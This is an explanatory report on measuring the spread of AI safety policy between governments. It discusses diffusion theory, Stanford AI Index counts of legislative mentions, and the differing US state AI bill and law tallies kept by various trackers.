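# Measuring and Forecasting How AI Safety Policy Spreads Between Governments

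## What does it mean for an AI safety policy to spread?

AI safety policy consists of the laws, rules and public offices that governments use to try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The field is young. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes a surge of activity in 2023, the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The European Union advanced its AI Act, Britain held an AI Safety Summit, China put an AI law on its legislative agenda, and US states passed narrower laws while Congress could not agree on a broad one.

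People who follow AI safety policy usually measure it by counting how often legislators mention AI, how many bills they pass, and how many countries have a safety institute. These counts can rise in many places at once, making a policy appear to spread, either because governments are influencing one another or because they are adopting similar policies independently. Political scientists have studied this distinction since the 1960s, mostly using policies such as lotteries, taxes and smoking bans.

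### Diffusion and convergence

Policy diffusion is the process by which governments' earlier policy choices influence another government's choice. "Government" here means the legislators, ministers and officials who make these choices. The usual wording comes from *Introduction*, an essay on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy by Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), which describes a country's decisions as "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Gilardi (2016) points out in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* that this definition concerns the process, not the outcome. Governments can follow one another in abandoning a policy. A government can also respond to its neighbour's law by studying it and deciding against it, but that government would not be included in a count of adopters.

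Convergence means that policies become more alike for any reason, including reasons that involve no influence between governments. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national AI strategies and found a great deal of convergence, with 71 supporting national AI research and 68 calling for ethical use of AI. The strategies differed much more on human rights and public participation. This doesn't show whether any government took its research goals from another, and Faveri and Bhasin warn that similar policies may be independent responses made at the same time.

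Diffusion can also produce policies that look quite different. A government may take one feature of a foreign template, mix several templates, or keep the name and change the content. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared the public lists in which governments record the AI systems they use. It found no evidence that the designs were growing more alike over time, and no clear grouping by region. Governments may still have borrowed from one another, so resemblance is a poor way to detect borrowing.

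### Galton's problem

Suppose two governments on different continents pass similar laws in 2024 requiring labels on AI-generated political videos. The second may have copied the first, or each may have acted independently, since ChatGPT reached both countries in the same month, both had elections coming, and voters in both had read similar alarming stories. The texts and dates of the laws would look the same in either case.

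Galton's problem is the difficulty of telling independent cases from copies. It is named after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who raised it at an anthropology meeting after Edward Tylor had compared marriage customs across some 350 peoples. Gilardi (2012), in *Interdependence*, quotes Galton's worry that some tribes might have drawn their customs from a common source, making them "duplicates of the same original". Tylor would then have had far fewer independent cases than it seemed. Laws raise the same problem. If twenty legislatures adapt one model bill (a template that an advocacy group, company or association writes for legislators), an analyst who treats the results as twenty separate judgments in the policy's favour has counted one idea twenty times. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and see copying where twenty legislatures reacted separately to the news.

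*Lawful but Awful* (2025) counts 37 states with laws against false information in 2016 and 102 in 2023. This rise could reflect diffusion, but states may also have been responding separately to the same events. Dozens of countries passed laws on health misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the release of ChatGPT then raised fears of realistic fakes in unlimited supply. Some of the 65 additional states may well have copied a neighbour, but the total doesn't show how many.

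Hays, Kachi and Franzese's *An m-STAR Model of Dynamic, Endogenous Interdependence* calls these two explanations common exposure and contagion, and adds a third, selection, in which governments that already think alike may seek each other out. In that case, members of a club of safety-minded governments would have similar laws because they already thought alike when they joined, and membership would have had no effect on their laws.

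Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, use the term "spurious diffusion" for a pattern that looks like diffusion but comes from independent reactions to the same pressure. They observe that this explanation assumes the problem has a fairly obvious solution, since otherwise many governments would be unlikely to reach it separately. A shared oddity, such as an unusual deadline or a repeated drafting error, is therefore better evidence of diffusion than a shared topic, which proves little, because the oddity is hard to explain without a common text. Before making a firm finding of diffusion, Das and Guha want evidence of a relationship between the adopters: a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or a record of why officials chose the design they did.

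Common exposure and contagion can also operate together. Simmons and colleagues note that an outside shock only presents governments with a decision, and that each may look at what the others are doing before deciding. This seems the most likely explanation for AI laws after ChatGPT, but it is harder to determine how much common exposure and contagion each contributed.

### Four reasons to follow another government

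When one government's policy does influence another's, researchers usually sort that influence into four mechanisms. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) found all four in the spread of smoking restrictions among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

Learning means adopting a policy because evidence from earlier adopters suggests it works. US states, for example, were more likely to imitate another state's health insurance programme for poor children if that programme had covered more children at low cost.

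Emulation means adopting a policy because respected or similar governments have it, whatever its results. A small town might ban smoking in restaurants because the big city nearby has done so and the councillors want their town to look as modern. Shipan and Volden compare learning to a child avoiding a hot burner after watching someone touch it, and emulation to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

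Competition means adopting or avoiding a policy because of its effect on investment, firms or markets relative to rival jurisdictions. For example, a government may cut corporate tax after its neighbour does because it fears that companies will leave. Competition can also block a policy. A city might delay a smoking ban because it fears that diners will drive to the next town.

Coercion means adopting or dropping a policy because a more powerful government imposes the change or attaches conditions or penalties. For example, US states raised their drinking ages under the threat of losing federal highway money. Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides or blocks the laws of a lower one, is also a form of coercion. State legislatures used it to stop cities from passing stricter smoking rules, a strategy the tobacco industry openly pursued.

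Braun and Gilardi put the underlying decision into a formula. In slightly plainer symbols, a government replaces an old policy with a new one when

E(new) × U(new) − E(old) × U(old) > C / p

U is the payoff that decision-makers get from a policy, in votes and in getting the policy they prefer. E, between 0 and 1, is how well they expect the policy to achieve its aim. C is the cost of finding and carrying out a change, and p is the chance that the attempt succeeds. In an invented example where both payoffs are 10, E(old) is 0.5, E(new) is 0.6, C is 1 and p is 0.5, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the government keeps the old policy.

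If good results abroad raise E(new) to 0.8, the left side becomes 3 and the government switches through learning. If a rival's tax cut makes the old policy less effective and lowers E(old) to 0.3, the left side is also 3, and the government switches through competition. A threatened penalty that cuts U(old) to 6 has the same effect, even though nobody has become more convinced that the new policy works. If prestige raises U(new) to 14, the left side is 3.4 and the government switches through a form of emulation. A record of adoptions alone would not distinguish these four cases. The formula also shows why good evidence may not be enough. If E(new) is 0.8 but U(new) is only 8 because voters dislike the policy, the left side is 1.4 and the government keeps the old policy.

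In actual decisions, several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and statistical tests have trouble separating them. A neighbour's smoking ban, for example, can offer a city a lesson, change where people eat and set an example to live up to. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2022) argue in *Theorizing policy diffusion* that the standard definitions themselves overlap, with emulation covering whatever the other three leave out. They also observe that governments that copy a policy to look modern very often carry it out only superficially, which matters a good deal for AI.

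### From attention to changed conduct

A policy passes through six stages, and it can stop at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | What an observer could record |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Politicians and officials take up the issue | Mentions in debates, hearings, speeches |
| Introduction | A legislator or minister formally proposes a law | Bills, their sponsors and their wording |
| Enactment | The legislature passes the law and any required signature follows | Votes, statutes, dates of signature |
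| Entry into force | The legal duties begin to bind | Start dates, implementing rules, postponements, court orders that suspend the law |
| Enforcement | An authority checks compliance and acts on breaches | Staff, budget, inspections, demands for documents, fines |
| Changed conduct | AI developers do something they would not otherwise have done | New tests, reports or delays to a release, against earlier practice or against developers outside the law's reach |

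Influence between governments can be strong at one stage of policymaking and weak at the next. In research on smoking bans, *Policy Diffusion* finds influence as early as the attention stage. How common bans are among the states a state is connected to helps predict some of the terms people there use to discuss the issue. Gilardi's 2016 article cites a study of the US Congress in which members whose home state already had a policy were more likely to sponsor a bill to adopt it nationwide, but the effect weakened as bills advanced. A researcher who counted only statutes might therefore have missed diffusion that a count of bills would have shown.

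The later stages are harder to observe, as government AI registers illustrate. Das and Guha cite a survey of 36 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that 35 used AI somewhere in government, but only three reported a mandatory register of uses, and ten more had a voluntary one. Agencies may also leave fields blank, and Das and Guha found that the most ambitiously designed registers often had large gaps. Counting registers therefore doesn't measure how complete they are.

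The stages also don't always come in order. Developers may change their conduct before a law takes effect, either to prepare for it or because a law elsewhere already binds them. A lack of fines can mean that everyone complies or that nobody is checking.

### What makes a proxy valid

A proxy is something easy to count that stands in for something hard to observe. Here, the hard thing to observe is real regulatory change, meaning binding duties that are in force, that an authority enforces and that developers follow. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a strict test, devised for psychological measurement. A measure is valid if the thing being measured exists and changes in it cause changes in the measure. Correlation is not enough, because bills and real regulation could rise together for years while public alarm drives both, then diverge when the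 alarm fades.

A good proxy changes when the thing it stands for changes, stays the same otherwise, and is counted the same way over time and across places. Speeding tickets, as a proxy for speeding, meet the first condition if police write more tickets when drivers go faster. They fail the second if the police chief doubles the patrols, because tickets then rise even though nobody is driving faster. They fail the third if one town includes warnings in its figures and the next town does not, so the two towns can't be meaningfully compared.

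Counts of AI laws can misstate how much policy has changed. When a regulator starts enforcing an old statute, a great deal changes but the count stays the same. The count also rises by four if a legislature splits one act into five, even though the policy is unchanged. Comparing countries is also difficult. Das and Guha found that an "AI register" in one place and an "algorithm dashboard" in another may list different kinds of things. Their 8,368 records do not represent 8,368 separate systems, because the same system can appear in several sources.

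Some disagreements about counts are disagreements about concepts, a distinction Adcock and Collier (2001) insist on in *Measurement Validity*. If one analyst considers a company's voluntary promise to a government to be regulation and another does not, better counting won't settle their disagreement. The definition of real regulatory change given above excludes promises that bind nobody, however useful they may be.

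### The measures, and one law from start to finish

Six measures recur in governments' work on AI safety:

- Published safety frameworks: documents in which a developer states which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.
- Incident reporting: a duty to tell a public authority when an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, serious harm.
- Outside audits: checks on a developer's models or safety practices by people independent of the developer.
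- Computing-power thresholds: cut-offs, in the number of calculations used to train a model, above which legal duties apply.
- AI safety institutes: government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate.
- Labels on AI-generated content: visible notices or hidden marks which show that AI produced a text, image, recording or video.

These policies do not all fit the six stages equally well. A computing-power threshold determines who has a duty but does not impose one, and a government can open a safety institute without requiring anything of developers. Incident reporting fits best, so it is the clearest example.

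Imagine a country called Kestria, where a chatbot's medical advice puts several people in hospital. Mentions of AI in parliament rise from 15 in one year to 160 in the next, which anyone tracking attention records as a breakthrough. Members introduce six bills, more than in any neighbouring country. Five fail in committee, and the sixth becomes the AI Incident Act, which gives developers 17 days to report a serious incident to the ministry of industry. Its drafters copied the text, including the 17-day deadline, from a neighbouring country without asking whether the law had worked there. This is diffusion in the strict sense, by emulation, and every international tracker counts the Act as another AI law.

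The act takes effect on the first of January, but its reporting duty covers only "serious incidents" as the minister defines them, and the minister publishes no definition for fourteen months. Until then the act is in force but requires nothing. When the definition appears, the ministry gives the work to two officials who have no power to demand documents. They open no investigations, and the minister tells parliament that the absence of fines proves full compliance. The officials receive nine incident reports that year, but these don't show that the act changed anyone's conduct, because all nine come from a single developer that already had to file them in a neighboring country and now sends Kestria a copy.

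## What do counts of AI mentions in legislatures measure?

In Kestria, the first sign of change was a jump in mentions of AI in parliament. The closest real equivalent is a count in the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 1,889 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the figure for 2016.

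Counts of AI mentions in legislatures measure how many parliamentary sessions included at least one person saying "artificial intelligence", in places that put searchable records online. They don't measure how seriously the world's legislators take AI.

### How Stanford counted

Stanford researchers searched the websites of parliaments for "artificial intelligence" in the local language, usually in the sections that hold minutes or transcripts. They counted one mention per session, however often the phrase came up. A day's debate on an AI bill therefore counts the same as a passing remark in a debate on fishing quotas. A debate about deepfakes or ChatGPT is not counted if nobody uses the full phrase.

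Counting by session also limits how high the count can go. A parliament that holds 150 sessions a year and mentions AI in 140 of them can add only ten more, however much its members' interest grows. The definition of a session probably varies between countries too. Spain recorded 314 mentions in 2024, and no parliament holds a full sitting on 314 days of the year, so the Spanish figure presumably includes committees.

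The sample consists of 73 places that the researchers treated as countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao. Stanford HAI describes it as "75 major countries", but it includes Andorra, San Marino, the Isle of Man and the Cayman Islands and omits Argentina, Indonesia, Israel and Turkey. The researchers tried to cover every country but could only use parliaments with accessible databases.

More seriously, the search missed several places that have produced binding AI rules. It did not include the European Parliament, which passed the EU AI Act. For the United States, the researchers searched only the website of Congress, so they did not count debates in state legislatures. China's National People's Congress does not publish full proceedings, so they searched the premier's annual report instead, which limits China to at most one mention a year. Yet Chinese regulators finalised mandatory labels for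 AI-generated content in March 2025, and California enacted a safety law for large AI developers that September, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### The 21% rise

The series' counts for the same year have changed a good deal between editions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023) found that mentions fell from 1,547 in 2021 to 1,340 in 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) found a steep rise from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. The 2025 edition lowered the 2023 figure to 1,557. Comparing the 2024 edition's figure for 2023 with the 2025 edition's figure for 2024 would suggest that mentions dropped by 13%.

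Britain's total fell by more than half between the 2024 and 2025 editions, although Stanford HAI said it had slightly adjusted its method and that the differences from earlier totals were minor. The 2024 edition reported 1,490 British mentions between 2016 and 2023, the most of any country. The 2025 edition reported 710, even though it covered one more year, and ranked Spain first.

Spain's figures, by contrast, are consistent across the editions. Its running total was 832 at the end of 2022, 886 at the end of 2023 and 1,200 at the end of 2024. The differences are about 54 mentions in 2023 and 314 in 2024, an increase of 260. The worldwide increase in 2024 was 332, so Spain may account for more than three quarters of it. Without Spain, mentions rose by about 5%.

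This is an estimate, because the 2023 and 2024 editions used slightly different samples and Stanford may have revised some of Spain's earlier figures. Spain's general election in July 2023 may explain the pattern, since a dissolved parliament holds few sessions in which anyone could mention AI. Spain had recorded 273 mentions in 2022, so much of the 2024 rise looks like a return to normal.

The 2026 edition of the AI Index dropped its count of AI mentions in legislatures worldwide. The policy chapter doesn't include the count, and Stanford HAI's methods appendix has no entry for it. The AI Index therefore has no comparable figure for 2025, the year of California's law.

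### Talk and law compared

Stanford HAI plotted each country's mentions against the number of AI-related laws it had passed. In general, countries with more mentions also passed more laws, with Belgium, Portugal and Russia as exceptions. The table below shows the clearest cases. Stanford published exact totals of mentions only for the top three countries. Its 2026 edition counted laws by a new method and only in the G20.

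| Country | Mentions, 2016–24 | AI-related laws, 2016–24 (2025 edition) | AI-related laws, 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1,200 | 11 | Not covered |
| United Kingdom | 710 | 10 | 6 |
| Ireland | 659 | 3 at most | Not covered |
| United States | Fewer than Ireland | 27 | 25 |
| Portugal | Fewer than Ireland | 20 | Not covered |
| Russia | Fewer than Ireland | 20 | 5 |
| Belgium | Fewer than Ireland | 18 | Not covered |

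Ireland is the clearest example of a country whose legislature mentions AI often but has passed few laws about it. It ranked second in the world for mentions in 2024, but it isn't among the 15 places with the most AI-related laws. AI developers in Ireland are still regulated, because the EU AI Act applies there directly. Neither sample includes the EU, so the count of Ireland's laws leaves out the Act, and the counts of mentions leave out the debates that produced it.

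Some of the opposite cases, countries with few AI mentions but many AI laws, may result from how Stanford collected the data. The 2025 edition's link for Belgian debates leads to the parliament of the Brussels region, while its Belgian laws come from the national gazette, so Belgium's count of mentions may be low because the researchers searched a regional parliament. Russia's count of laws fell from 20 to five under the 2026 edition's method, which makes it much less of an exception, but Portugal's case remains unexplained.

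The number of these laws is also a poor measure of binding safety duties, because laws qualify by mentioning AI. One Belgian law set up a committee to advise the government on AI. A Russian law created a framework for sharing anonymised personal data, partly to support AI development.

The overall correlation between AI mentions and AI laws only weakly supports using mentions as a proxy, because a busy parliament tends to produce more debates and more laws on almost any subject. The two counts could rise together even if talk about AI had no effect on AI law. A better comparison would divide mentions by the number of sessions held and count only laws that place duties on AI developers.

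### What people say when they mention AI

Stanford HAI's 2023 edition printed five mentions from 2022, chosen to show a range of countries. In Zambia, a minister told the National Assembly about a plan to use AI in seasonal weather forecasts. In Brazil, a member discussing whether parents could work from home brought up a book that lists AI among the forces changing jobs. Australia's industry minister wanted a public fund to help turn the country's expertise in AI and robotics into manufacturing.

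The other two quotations were closer to regulation. A British member asked how regulators would deal with automated decisions that might embed discrimination, and a Japanese member argued that the constitution needed stronger protection for personal data and individual choice. Each of the five quotations would add one to the count, though none was about the dangers of the most advanced models. They were hand-picked, so they can't show what share of all mentions concern regulation.

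A mention can also come from someone trying to prevent regulation. In 2025, US senators considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and then removed it from a spending bill. Stanford's rule would have counted a session spent arguing for the ban the same as one spent arguing for a safety law.

The proxy therefore fails two of the conditions set out earlier. It rises even when no regulation is coming, and Stanford hasn't counted mentions the same way over time or across places. It does respond to real surges of interest, such as the one after ChatGPT's release, but a count of newspaper headlines would too.

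### Witnesses before Congress

The 2026 edition measures attention differently, by counting witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI. There were five in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI's researchers searched for hearings using terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm", then checked by hand that AI was the main subject. They found 425 witness appearances at 107 hearings.

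Counting witnesses at committee hearings removes most of the trivial mentions, because a committee has to set aside time and invite people, which takes more commitment than a remark in a speech. But the count overstates the activity, because each hearing had about four witnesses on average. The 102 witnesses in 2025 probably represent about 25 hearings.

The series also records which sector witnesses came from. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025. Government's share fell from 35% to 10%, and academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although the "other" category, which includes charities and campaign groups, is slightly larger at 38%. The early percentages are based on few witnesses, so the size of the shift is less certain than its direction.

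Industry's share is growing, but the data don't show whether Congress is hearing more arguments against regulation as a result. It may be, though companies can ask for rules as well as oppose them, and they know things about their own models that legislators need to hear. Someone would have to code what the witnesses asked for to find out what the change means.

The subjects of the hearings help somewhat. General AI governance drew 113 witnesses between 2017 and 2025, and national security and defence drew 74. But the count doesn't show the direction of policy. Congressional attention in 2025 was more than five times its 2022 level, while federal policy moved away from regulation. In January 2025 the White House revoked the previous administration's order on safe AI, which had included reporting requirements for advanced models, and in December it ordered the Justice Department to challenge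 state AI laws in court.

### Does attention come before law?

It is still reasonable to track attention, because legislators have limited time and an issue usually has to take priority over others before anyone drafts a bill, holds hearings and finds the votes. Political scientists call this process agenda-setting. On this view, attention is nearly necessary for a new law, so a legislature where nobody mentions AI is unlikely to regulate it soon. A very low count is therefore more informative than a high one, if the researchers searched the right records.

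The AI Index's figures are slight evidence that changes in the number of AI-related laws follow changes in mentions of AI by about a year. Mentions fell in 2022 and rose in 2023, and the number of laws fell in 2023 and rose in 2024. Two matching movements are far too few to establish a pattern, especially given the revisions described above.

The best evidence concerns what people say about a policy rather than how often they mention it. *Policy Diffusion*, the 2021 article by Fabrizio Gilardi, Charles Shipan and Bruno Wüest, used topic models, which are statistical methods for finding groups of words that tend to appear together. It found that smoking bans influenced other states as early as the attention stage.

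The texts were newspaper articles from 49 US states. According to PoliSciData, a website for political science textbooks and data, earlier adoptions strongly predicted how much the articles discussed a smoking ban's practical effects on people and businesses. They did not predict moral arguments about whether a ban was right. This makes sense, since a ban in a neighbouring state provides new facts about what happens to restaurants, but not about whether the state should protect people from smoke.

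If the same is true of AI, the useful signal would be a change in the kind of argument legislators make. If legislators in another state started discussing what California's reporting duty has cost developers, or what the reports have revealed, that would suggest influence from California. A speech about whether AI is dangerous would be weaker evidence, because people everywhere were reading the same news. A count of mentions treats both kinds of speech alike. However, the smoking study used newspapers, and legislators may not talk about an issue the way journalists do.

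Searching for narrower terms would take less work than topic models. A search for "superintelligence" or "catastrophic risk" would leave out the Zambian weather forecast and most speeches about investment. "Catastrophic risk" looks more promising, because California's 2025 law defines it, and legislators in another state who use the term may have read that law. Mentions of "superintelligence" are more likely to follow news coverage. Searches for either term would still count speeches by people who think the danger is exaggerated, and both terms are rare enough that a handful of speeches could double a legislature's score.

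A researcher could test whether narrower terms predict better by comparing legislatures that mention AI equally often and checking whether those that use the narrower terms go on to pass safety duties sooner. California's history suggests that the prediction would be imprecise. Its legislators passed a bill on testing advanced models in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In June 2025 a report he had commissioned warned of "irreversible harms" from AI, and three months later he signed a different safety law. A count of "catastrophic risk" in the legislature's debates might have predicted that a bill would pass in 2024, but it couldn't have predicted the veto.

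## What do tallies of AI bills and laws measure?

Bills and laws come later in the policy process than speeches, so tallies of them track binding duties slightly more closely. The improvement is small because most AI bills fail and most AI laws impose no duties on the companies that build AI. The safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, for example, counts in a tally of bills but not in a tally of laws. In 2025, by one tracker's count, US state legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills and enacted 144 laws, two of which dealt with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

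Other trackers give quite different totals for the same year, so a total means little without the rule behind it.

### One year, several totals

Stanford HAI counted 131 state AI laws for 2024 in its AI Index. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 99 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Their counts for 2025 were nearly the same, at 150 and 144 respectively.

Other counts of laws for 2025 were further apart. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reported 159, plus 37 on data centres, using the count kept by Babwah Brennen's technology policy centre at New York University. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, gave a figure of roughly 100. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group,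 found 73. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, listed only 20, and governors had yet to decide on nine of those.

Counts of bills vary just as widely. Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* reports that an official of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and their staff, told the committee that it had tracked over 1,200 bills in 2025. *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, by CAID, a research group at the University of Denver, gives a figure of 657. For 2026, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, gives a figure of more than 1,500.

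| Who counted | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | – | 131 in 2024; 150 in 2025 | Laws with "artificial intelligence" in the final text |
| MultiState | 634 in 2024; 1,208 in 2025 | 99 in 2024; 144 in 2025 | Anything its staff judge to be AI-related |
| Babwah Brennen | – | 159 in 2025; 109 by 1 July 2026 | AI laws, with data-centre laws counted separately |
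| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | More than 1,000 in 2025 | Roughly 100 in 2025 | AI-related bills and laws |
| NCSL, via Citizen Portal | Over 1,200 in 2025 | No total; roughly 45 states in 2025 | Measures that states "adopted or enacted" |
| Transparency Coalition | – | 73 in 2025 | AI laws in 27 states |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 in 2025 | 11 signed and nine awaiting a governor in 2025 | Bills likely to affect private companies |
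| CAID | 657 in 2025 | – | Bills whose main subject is AI |
| Engine | More than 1,500 in 2026 | – | AI-related bills in 45 states |

### Why the totals differ

Stanford counts laws by keyword search, which catches laws that have little to do with regulating AI. A $1.26 billion Massachusetts act of 2024 to modernise government computer systems was counted because $25 million of the money was for AI and machine learning. The search also misses laws that regulate AI under another name, such as "synthetic media" or "automated decision system". For 2024, Stanford HAI added any AI law on MultiState's tracker that the search had missed, so its total could hardly have been lower than MultiState's. The 32 extra laws in Stanford's total are probably ones that mention AI but that MultiState's staff didn't consider to be about it.

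Stanford HAI's 2026 edition describes a stricter rule that counts a law only if the phrase is in its final text. That may be why its total for 2025 is so close to MultiState's. But Stanford seems not to have revised its older figures. The state-by-state totals add up to 265 laws in the 2025 edition and 416 in the 2026 edition, a difference of 151, which is almost exactly the 150 laws reported for 2025. So in the rise from 131 to 150, the first figure may have been counted under a broader rule than the second. Stanford's figures show growth of 15% in a year, while MultiState's show 45%.

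MultiState judges by topic which laws to count. Its clients have different reasons to care about AI, and MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) describes the tally as a combination of their perspectives. The tally includes task forces, budget items, facial recognition and self-driving cars. Babwah Brennen's team had to make a similar choice about data centres. Adding the team's 37 data-centre laws would bring the total for 2025 to 196, though many such laws concern electricity bills.

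The AEI figure of roughly 100 seems to be out of date. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa wrote in February 2026 that 38 states had enacted AI laws in 2025, but Babwah Brennen counted 39 by 1 July 2025 and 46 by the end of the year. NCSL had published the same figures as AEI, 38 states and around 100 measures, in the summer of 2025, and its official later told the Arizona committee that the number of states was roughly 45. If the AEI article repeated NCSL's summer figures, it left out everything that California and other states enacted in the autumn. NCSL's figures would still not match a count of statutes taken on the same day, because its phrase "adopted or enacted" also covers resolutions, which legislatures adopt without making law.

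The Future of Privacy Forum's total is low because it deliberately excludes bills that only mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on elections, housing and public education. Gluck and colleagues left these out because they are less likely to create duties for companies. But their count of "enacted" bills includes some that had passed both chambers and still awaited a governor's signature. California Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed some of them, including one on chatbots for children.

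Analysts who try to count the same thing can still disagree. In November 2025, MultiState listed 26 new laws with mandates for private companies that develop or use AI. Its list includes only seven of the 11 signed laws on the Future of Privacy Forum's list. One of the four it omits is Montana's law requiring a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Fourteen of MultiState's 26 laws don't appear anywhere on the Forum's list, including a Maryland law on how health insurers may use AI to review treatment.

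Counts of bills aimed at the private sector also differ. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, cites 589 such bills in NCSL's records for 2025. Gluck and colleagues sorted 1,033 bills from NCSL's records for the same year and found 295 that set obligations for industry. (Their two groups add up to 980, so 53 bills are unaccounted for.) Different cut-off dates may explain some of the gap between 589 and 295, but most of it is probably due to bills that concern companies without setting obligations for them.

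Tallies also depend on how legislatures package and schedule bills. New York passed its rules on AI companions as part of a budget bill, which counts as one law however many AI provisions it contains. Legislators there also often introduce the same proposal in both chambers. MultiState counts each pair as two bills when introduced but one law when enacted, which makes the success rate look lower than it is. In most states, a bill introduced in an odd-numbered year can still pass the following year. MultiState's figures show laws enacted falling from 16% of bills introduced in 2024 to 12% in 2025, and this carryover may explain some of the drop.

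These rules affect trends because the trackers' errors change over time. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts under 200 bills in 2023, while CAID found 328 that year with a definition that sounds narrower. By 2025, MultiState's figure was nearly twice CAID's. AI bills increased at least sixfold in those two years by MultiState's count and doubled by CAID's. CAID searched old and new bills with the same terms, so its figure is probably the better guide to growth. MultiState's tracking may have widened as its clients became more interested in AI.

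### Two global counts that don't join up

The AI Index's worldwide figures have a bigger break between the 2025 and 2026 editions. For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI searched legislative websites in 116 places and found 204 AI-related laws passed between 2016 and 2024, including 30 in 2023 and 40 in 2024. For the 2026 edition, it used data from Digital Policy Alert, an outside database, covered only G20 countries, and counted 11 laws in 2025.

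AI lawmaking did not collapse between the two editions, although putting them on one graph would show it falling by nearly three quarters in a year. The new sample drops Portugal, Belgium and Spain, which together had 49 of the 204 laws. The change of source also altered the totals for countries in both samples, with Japan going from four laws to ten and China from four to one. Stanford HAI warns that the numbers may differ because its method changed, but readers who see only each year's headline figure won't know that.

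Both counts also leave out the EU AI Act and China's labelling rules, because they cover only acts of national legislatures.

### Sorting bills by what they would do

Better counting can fix some of these problems, but it can't show what the bills contain. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) tried to measure that directly. They first searched about 1.45 million state bills for those about AI.

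The method is similar to the one behind CAID's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, which the same researchers built. They downloaded bills from Plural Policy, which collects them from all 50 states, and ran about 128 search patterns over the titles and, where available, the full text. Core patterns, such as "neural network", "deepfake" and "automated decision system", match bills whose main subject is AI. Adjacent patterns match bills in which AI is a tool or a concern in another field, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. The team tested the patterns on about 650 hand-coded bills and removed 36 patterns that were too general, including "bias", "token" and "temperature", which had matched unrelated bills.

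The researchers also checked their results against NCSL's database. CAID reports that its search captures all the bills that appear in both sources, but this would be true of any search. The share of NCSL's AI bills that the search missed would be a better measure of its completeness.

Langehennig and Roney identified 3,124 bills that they were confident concerned AI, or about two in every thousand. A large language model then labeled each bill regulatory, promotional or procedural, and people checked a share of the labels. The model labeled 61.7% of the bills, about 1,930, regulatory. One in four was purely procedural, meaning that it set up a task force, ordered a study or required a report without making substantive policy. The remaining 13% or so promoted AI.

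This improves on a raw count because it applies one rule to every state. It also separates out the bills that would regulate something, which may be only 25 of a legislature's 40 AI bills. But "regulatory" is still a broad label. In the ordinary sense, it covers a bill that makes it a crime to share a sexual deepfake and a bill that restricts how police use AI, though neither necessarily requires anything of an AI developer. A single label also hides mixed bills, such as one that orders a study and bans a practice until the study is finished. And most of the 3,124 bills never became law.

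### From 1,208 bills to two laws

We can use MultiState's 2025 figures to narrow that year's bills down to the laws that matter most for AI safety. Here, "deployers" are organisations that use an AI system in their business.

| Step | Number | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced | 1,208 | – |
| AI-related laws enacted | 144 | 12% |
| Laws with mandates on private developers or deployers | 28 | 19% |
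| Laws on catastrophic risk from advanced models | 2 | 7% |

Of the 116 laws that drop out at the third step, 67 mainly restrict deepfakes, 27 contain no mandates and 22 bind only public bodies. The two laws that remain at the end, one for every 604 bills, are the frontier AI laws of California and New York, which require developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

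Even the 28 laws include many that place no mandates on developers. Of the 26 that MultiState had found by November, only ten did, and some of those were very narrow. An Oregon law, for example, bars anything that isn't human from calling itself a nurse. New York's frontier law, which the governor signed in December, brings the number of laws with developer mandates to at least 11.

The calculation assumes that MultiState's topic judgements are correct. It treats the 1,208 bills as separate proposals, although New York's paired bills inflate the number, and all 144 laws as products of 2025, although Virginia's governor signed two of them in 2024. It also assumes that no deepfake law binds an AI company, but Texas now requires AI apps and websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. The figure of 28 is therefore probably a little low, and some laws about government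 use may also reach private companies that sell to the state. None of this changes the last step, because the trackers agree about which laws it covers.

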